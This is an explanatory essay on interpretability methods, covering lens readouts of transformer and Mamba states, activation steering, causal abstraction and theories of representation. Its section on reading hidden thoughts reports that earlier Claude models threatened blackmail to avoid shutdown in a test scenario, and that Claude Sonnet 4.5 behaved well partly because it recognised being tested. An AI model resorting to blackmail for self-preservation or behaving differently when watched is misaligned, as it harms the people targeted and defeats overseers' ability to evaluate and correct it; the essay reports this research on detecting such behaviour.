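The J-space and the brain's workspace differ mainly in how information enters and how it stays there. In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either sets off a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity or fades away. Dehaene and Naccache call this burst ignition and consider it a reliable signature of conscious access. Later analyses by the Anthropic team found something similar: ambiguous evidence stayed ambiguous in the first layers, but the J-space soon settled on one interpretation. The J-space also seemed too large, since it holds about 25 concepts and human working memory holds three or four items. However, many of the 25 overlap, and further analysis reduced them to about six distinct ideas, with one or two per layer.

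A transformer also has no recurrent loops to sustain a representation while it processes a token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that its successive layers and its reading of its own output may partly make up for this. In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study AI consciousness point out that there is no evidence of separate modules in Claude for a workspace to connect, which makes it less clear what "global broadcast" would mean.

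### Lenses for recurrent states

Mamba models do carry a state from one token to the next, although each layer's state is separate and does not form the loops found in the brain. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues had applied the tuned lens to recurrent language models, along with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Such methods can transfer from transformers and can even benefit from the compressed state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the J-lens to the state itself. They treated the state s_ℓ as one long list of numbers and averaged its effect on the final residual stream:

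J_ℓ^s = average over prompts and t of (∂Z / ∂s_(ℓ,t))

Z is the sum of the final activations over positions, so the derivative includes effects that reach the output through later states. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ^s gives a vector in the same coordinates as the final residual stream, and the model's unembedding turns that vector into words.

Wang and Reid tested this on six families of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept such as the first result in a sum. They scored each concept by its best rank across all layers. A concept that ranks first scores 1, one that ranks tenth scores about 0.5, and one outside the top 100 scores 0. The table shows average scores for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. For the right-hand column, they scrambled the state's coordinates before combining the two readouts.

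| Task family | Residual stream | State | Both | Both, with the state scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Translation | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Two-step facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

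The state lens outperformed the residual-stream lens on every family. Combining the two usually worked better still, so each readout contains information that the other lacks. The poetry result means little, because a scrambled state scores nearly the same as the real one. The small model may not plan its rhymes, or it may plan them in a form that the lens cannot read.

The state lens also did better in Mamba-1 and Mamba-3, though not on every family. These scores measure whether the lens finds the concept, not whether the model answers correctly.

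### Concepts that persist

Researchers can also track a concept's rank from word to word. Wang and Reid gave Mamba-2 an unfinished sentence about the US state that is home to the Space Needle. It ended with "shares its northern border with", and the model correctly added "Canada". In one layer's state, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, however, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border" and returned at the last word.

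The recurrent state therefore preserved the city, Seattle, while the residual stream did not show it. But to answer the question, the model has to identify Washington, and it could do that without first identifying Seattle. A concept can stay readable because it is associated with the subject, even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

A question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald gave the opposite pattern. "May" became readable in the residual stream towards the end of the prompt, but it never entered the top 100 in the state. Mamba-2 still gave the right month number, 5. So the state doesn't hold every intermediate concept until the model needs it, or at least not in a form this lens can detect.

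Wang and Reid made a broader measurement using lists of 80 words. Near the end of a list, between six and eight earlier words ranked in the top five somewhere in the states of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, compared with about two in the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. Part of the difference could come from the number of places searched, since Mamba has 63 layers with a fitted state lens and Pythia has only 32 layers in all. Mamba-2's count rose from 3.1 to 6.7 when Wang and Reid searched 63 layers instead of 23.

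### Saying a concept and reasoning with it

To see whether the models use what the lens finds, Wang and Reid edited the activations. They first used the exchange method from the Claude experiments. Exchanging two components can backfire, because if an activation already contains more of the new concept than of the old one, the exchange reduces the new one. They therefore developed an edit that always moves from the old direction, a, towards the new one, b:

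new x = x + |x · a| (b − a)

They call this sign-guarded steering because it moves towards b even when x · a is negative. In the tests below, they edited the residual stream and the recurrent state together, except in Pythia, which has no recurrent state. Nemotron-3.5 is a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers. The middle columns show how often the new concept entered the model's top five predictions when they prompted the model for an item from a category, such as a country. The right-hand columns cover two-step questions.

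| Model | New concept in top five, exchange | New concept in top five, sign-guarded | Two-step answer right before editing | Two-step answer changed as intended, exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 61% | 75% | 21% | 6% |
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 22% | 7% |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 28% | 8% |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 30% | 7% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 21% | 100% | 54% | 17% |

The guarded edit was very good at making a model output a concept, partly because the size of the edit differs between the methods. It was much less useful for changing an answer that depends on the concept. For example, if the question is about a scientist's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer becomes "Isaac", but the edited models often output "Newton".

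This limitation may not come from recurrence, since Pythia has no recurrent state and did no better. All the small models also got most of the two-step questions wrong before any edit, and an edit can do little if the model cannot reliably work out the second step. In earlier work by Wang and Reid, the larger Qwen 3.6 27B gave the intended answer in 47 of 90 cases, though with a different kind of edit.

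However, how easily a state's content can be read is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. In separate runs that used slightly different lenses and edited only the state, Mamba-3 gave the intended two-step answer in 19 of 90 cases, compared with 1 of 90 for control directions. Mamba-2 gave it in 1 of 90, even though its state lens had worked well. When Wang and Reid inserted a word into the state and asked the model to name it, Nemotron-3.5 did so in 93 of 99 cases and Mamba-2 in 4 of 99.

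The location of an edit also matters. Sign-guarded steering of Mamba-3's state alone produced the intended two-step answer in 16 of 90 cases, but steering the state and the residual stream together never produced it. The joint edit may make the new concept so strong that the model just outputs it, although the saved outputs don't establish the cause.

A readout shows that a lens can turn a state into a word. Measurements at later positions are needed to show that the state keeps that word available. To show that the model reasons with the word, an edit must change an answer other than the word itself. The spider and ant swap in Claude passes this last test, but most of the results for small recurrent models do not.

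### Reading a model that may be hiding something

Researchers at Anthropic use lenses to look for thoughts that a model does not write down. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Earlier Claude models had sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers removed these and similar words from the J-space, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

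Anthropic takes this as evidence that the good behaviour depended partly on recognising a test. Nanda agrees there is probably some effect but points to a confound. Removing "fictional" from the J-space also makes the model less likely to write the word, and not having written that the scenario is fictional may itself change the model's later behaviour. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

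Averaging is one source of error, because some positions have very noisy derivatives that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement, the J++ lens, that sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one linear map per layer, but it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the original lens.

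A list of single words also cannot show how concepts relate. "Fake", "leverage" and "threat" could describe the model's own plan or its view of someone else's. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn activations into full sentences by training two copies of a language model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

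The procedure doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could develop a code in which a phrase carries information that its ordinary meaning doesn't express. But the descriptions became more informative over training, and during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases in which the model recognised an evaluation without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the audit findings with other methods, which is necessary because readers easily believe fluent sentences.

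### Two teams change their aims

These tools describe what a model represents but not how its weights compute it. Two of the largest interpretability teams have decided that pursuing such partial understanding is a better use of their effort for now. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

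Part of the reason was the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it had studied for much of 2024. The autoencoders reconstructed activations with a substantial error that showed no sign of disappearing, and it was unclear how useful reducing it would be. The results of interventions are also hard to interpret because networks compensate for ablations, as the hybrid models did when they lost the Address block.

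The main example for the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. Google DeepMind still regards complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not rule out that it could succeed with more time.

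Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to decompose networks into understandable components and explain how they interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

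The change also reflects how models have developed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseers depend more on reading a model's activations when it writes down less of its reasoning.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons too early. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, were easy to interpret, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata attributes the difficulty mostly to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and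 training data unchanged, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that individual neurons are interpretable in neural networks generally, including most neurons in language models. If so, researchers could study neurons directly, without first training a second network to decompose a model's activations.

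## Why a known mechanism does not settle what a state means

Even if most neurons turn out to be easy to label, a neuron's causes and effects may not determine which label is right. The argument is that an intervention on an internal state shows what that state causes, but different descriptions of that state can imply all the same effects. If both claims are true, choosing among the descriptions takes further evidence or a further assumption.

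Few people dispute the first premise. The second depends on what it takes for a description to fit, which the theory of causal abstraction defines precisely.

### One network and two algorithms

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables makes interventions on the two have the same effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

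τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L_i is the network after an intervention i, H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching intervention, and τ is the map between their states. Changing the network, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm and running it.

Take a made-up network that adds three numbers, a, b and c:

h_1 = a + b, h_2 = b, h_3 = c

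output = h_1 + h_3

One algorithm for adding a, b and c first computes S = a + b and then S + c. Another first computes T = b + c and then a + T. We can test them by running the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives hidden values of 3, 2 and 3, and replacing the intermediate value with the one from the inputs 4, 5 and 7.

For the first algorithm, this means replacing h_1. No single unit holds T, but the hidden values can be rewritten without losing information as a = h_1 − h_2, b = h_2 and T = h_2 + h_3. An experimenter can then change T while keeping a and b fixed, and convert the result back to h_1, h_2 and h_3.

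| Algorithm | New intermediate value | Hidden units after the exchange | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = a + b, then S + c | S = 9 | 9, 2, 3 | 12 | 12 |
| T = b + c, then a + T | T = 12 | 3, 2, 10 | 13 | 13 |

Both algorithms pass, and they would pass for any other inputs, if we allow linear recodings as well as maps onto single units. If we prefer maps onto single units, we will say that the network adds a and b first, because one unit holds their sum. But the interventions give no reason for that preference.

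### Any network and any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
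- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some output layers can never rank certain words first, but it seems to hold in practice.

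Together these assumptions let the map act as a lookup table. Because each input leaves distinct activations, the map can identify the input, run the algorithm on it and write the intermediate values into coordinates reserved for them. After an experimenter replaces one of these values, the reverse map finds the answer the algorithm would now give and selects activations that make the rest of the network produce it. The map therefore carries out the whole algorithm, while the network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce the output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

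The researchers also trained some of these maps, because a proof that they exist doesn't show that anyone can find them. They compared maps based on single neurons, rotations of a layer's activations, and reversible neural networks of increasing size. They scored each map by the percentage of interchange interventions after which the network's answer matched the algorithm's.

In the first task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to judge whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the items matched in both or in neither. With rotations as maps, the score for an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer. A researcher might conclude that the network computes the two comparisons early and then merges them. With reversible networks as maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer indicated where the merging happened. The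 most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

An algorithm that only copies the first item before comparing everything stayed near 50% with all maps, probably because the maps were too small. Geiger and colleagues write that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn the required maps, which fits the results for this algorithm but not for the others.

The second task used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but complex maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't solve the task, so in these cases the match must come from the map. The maps failed when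 the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

### Whether linear maps are a principled choice

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. For them, a system implements a computation if the computation is an abstraction of the system after some permitted recoding, and they leave open which recodings to permit. If every recoding is permitted, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. They accept this result because each map still gives an experimenter full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think many of these maps lack explanatory value, which depends on predicting what the system will do in new cases.

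They illustrate this with the same task of comparing pairs. One circuit checks each pair and then compares the results. Another checks the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four items. We can still work out whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "alike", the second must match too. The second circuit therefore implements the first one's algorithm after a recoding. But an experimenter who wants to change the result for the first pair without changing the result for the second has to replace the rule that computes the final answer.

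Suppose a child has passed the test with shapes and faces. If the child has a general way of comparing relations, we should expect the child to pass with arrows as soon as they can tell up from down. A recoding that is foreign to how the child's mind works gives no reason to expect this.

One argument for linear maps is that a layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so later parts of the network can use linearly encoded information in one step. This argument is strongest for the state in linear attention, because queries read the state linearly and updates are linear in it. It is weaker for older recurrent networks, some of which store sequences as non-linear "onion representations". Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable with a non-linear representation.

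The results for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters also favour linear maps. During training, the score with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex maps scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot justify the intuition formally. The rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may have learned part of the task.

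Requiring the recoding to be linear also leaves a choice between allowing any linear map and allowing only rotations. In the example, a linear recoding of the adding network's hidden units makes the second algorithm pass, but no rotation would. Which algorithm the network implements therefore depends on that choice.

I would treat linearity as a hypothesis about how later parts of a network read a state, and test it on inputs that were not used to fit the map. Geiger and colleagues cite similar work from 2025, in which Jing Huang and others found that variables identified with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

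### Counting the explanations of a small network

Simple maps can also have rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits by deleting neurons and connections in every combination, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. In tests using interchange interventions, 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm, scored perfectly.

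One neuron can have two readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we raise the threshold to 0.75.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Width of the hidden layers | Circuit readings (median) | Matches to algorithms (median) |
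|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 38 | 8 |
| 5 neurons | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had just one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Some of these conflicts seem mild. A network can contain two circuits that each compute XOR, just as some hybrid models have a second route to the same answer. The different gate readings of one neuron are harder to reconcile. The rival descriptions of ARC's 432-parameter network, by contrast, can both be true because they cover different parts of its computation.

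It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone, but those layers were only three neurons wide.

### Information, use and error

Theories of content are meant to explain what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a family of such theories in which a state has a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and takes part in internal processes that serve some task. He adds that there is not yet a strong consensus about what representation is.

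Correlation alone is too easy to find to settle what a state means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that, under a mild assumption, a language model's word vectors contain exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the original sentence does. Information in the strict sense also cannot be false. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes.

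Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore asks for three things, namely information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, and proposes a test for each. The first test is a probe. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h). Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

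The second test is an ablation that removes the information about one property, leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model does worse. For example, the language model BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in the gap in "The man with the children … at us". If BERT uses the grammatical number of the nouns, erasing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But an erasure that also damaged BERT's information about the sentence's structure could have the same effect, so Harding requires a control.

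Nobody knows in advance how the rest of the model reads the information, so Harding proposes reducing the information available to every probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. Harding suggests that these probes should be linear and no larger than necessary, but treats both constraints as open to revision. The question about linear maps therefore comes up again in the test for use.

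The third test concerns mistakes. In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher tests this by changing the activation to indicate a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, misrepresentation is a good explanation of the failure.

We can call something a mistake only relative to a standard, and Harding gets one by stipulating the task. Geiger and colleagues show why the mechanism can't provide that standard. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one odd input. We can say that it implements a simple comparison algorithm and misrepresents that input. We can also write a more complicated algorithm that includes the odd answer as a rule. This one fits the network perfectly, so under it the network makes no mistake. To say that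 the network misrepresents the input, we have to prefer the less accurate description, perhaps because simpler algorithms tend to predict better.

Some philosophers drop the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, so a test for representation need not include it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the condition redundant for its own purposes.

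I think the third condition is useful because it reveals differences that the first two don't. In associative recall, the activation at the 3 in "C 3" could stand for the key or for the previous symbol. Suppose we insert a meaningless symbol, as in "C x 3", and the activation now carries x. Although the causes are the same on both readings, the activation is wrong if it stands for the key and right if it stands for the previous symbol. In the second case, the error occurs in a later layer that treats the previous symbol as the key.

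### Concepts and whole propositions

Most of the tests so far look for a single property or concept. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this isn't enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole proposition leaves out the model's attitude to it. The model could believe that an earthquake has happened, suppose so for the sake of argument, or aim to bring one about.

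Chalmers proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's most important attitudes to propositions. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

Current methods provide parts of such a log. Some edits to a model's weights make it generate text that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, including advice for visitors to travel there. But the edited model still doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit has changed something narrower than a belief. Sparse autoencoders mostly yield concepts rather than propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer in 2024 with probes that detect names and countries, then identify which of them the model has bound together, producing propositions such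 as "Greg lives in Italy".

A linear-attention state also binds keys to values, since each write is the product of the two. But the product could be the same whether the text asserts a fact, supposes it or quotes a lie. A model can have a concept active without giving it the right role, as when the edited models answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac".

What a state means may also depend on things outside the model. Many philosophers hold that two people with identical brains could mean different liquids by "water" if they lived among different liquids. If the same is true of AI systems, the weights and activations don't fully determine what a state is about. Chalmers suggests that for many purposes we can use descriptions that don't depend on the surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here".

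### A shape predicted in advance

The best case for reading content from activations comes from a study in which a theory predicted how the activations would be arranged before anyone examined them. Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. It has an 80% chance of emitting a 1 in A and a 20% chance in B, and after each symbol it has a 10% chance of switching states. An observer who sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is.

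| Symbols seen | Probability that the source is now in A |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 1, 1 | 84% |
| 1, 0 | 43% |

Each of these probabilities is a belief state, and here they all lie on a line. For a source with three hidden states, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to one, so it is a point in a triangle. For some sources, the points an observer can reach form a fractal.

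*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports an experiment with a source of this kind, called Mess3. The researchers trained a transformer to predict Mess3's symbols and recorded the residual stream at every position for all inputs. They then looked for a linear projection of the final activations onto the triangle. The projected points closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match was closer when prediction loss was lower.

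This evidence avoids several of the earlier problems because the theory fixed the target in advance, the map was linear, and a detailed fractal is much harder to match by accident than a single label. It also fits a family of theories, mentioned by Williams and colleagues, in which content comes from a structural correspondence between internal states and what they represent.

The projection is limited evidence, though. A network that predicts the next symbol well must output probabilities that depend on the belief state, so some trace of the geometry should appear near the output anyway. Like a probe, the projection also doesn't show that later layers use the geometry. Testing that would require moving an activation to another point in the triangle and checking whether the predictions change accordingly.

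Even here, a point in the triangle could represent either the present state of the source or the symbols to come. A belief about the source affects the predictions only through the symbols it makes more likely, and two different hidden sources can produce exactly the same statistics. With ordinary text, there is also no predicted shape to look for, because nobody knows the process that generated the text.

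The theory also applies only to networks that infer a hidden state from what they observe. Torre and colleagues trained recurrent networks to imitate similar sources but gave them only noise as input, so the networks had no observations from which to form a belief.

### Whether prediction and control are enough

One response is that a good explanation only has to predict what a network will do and show how to change it. On this view, it doesn't matter that several explanations pass, just as it doesn't matter that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics with the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this view reasonable. They cite a dispute over interventions that may work by activating pathways a network doesn't normally use, in which defenders of the method replied that the resulting explanations still allowed prediction and control.

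Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of biology, where researchers describe the same organism as cells, organs or part of an ecosystem, depending on what they want to explain. They question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. A larger sparse autoencoder often splits one feature into several, which is a problem if there is a single correct set of features, but much less of one if the right level of detail depends on the purpose.

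*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the opposite view, that a network contains its own explanation in the structures it learned. It calls a researcher's explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, which rules out explanations that only reproduce the outputs. However, comparing an algorithm's variables with activations requires a map between them, and many of the rival explanations of the XOR network also match its activations. The definition therefore needs some restriction on maps before it can single out one explanation.

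Chalmers objects to dispensing with content on different grounds. An algorithmic account may predict a system's behaviour better than one in terms of goals and beliefs, but people may be unable to follow it. The algorithmic account can also miss general patterns and leave out why the system acted as it did.

The appeal to prediction is more convincing if the predictions cover new inputs and further training, as Geiger and colleagues recommend. A model that aims at an outcome should behave differently from one that merely expects it, at least in some situations, so broad enough predictions would distinguish the two. The case of "C x 3" is harder because both readings of the activation predict the same wrong answer, and we can't use either one to locate the mistake until someone says what the activation is for.
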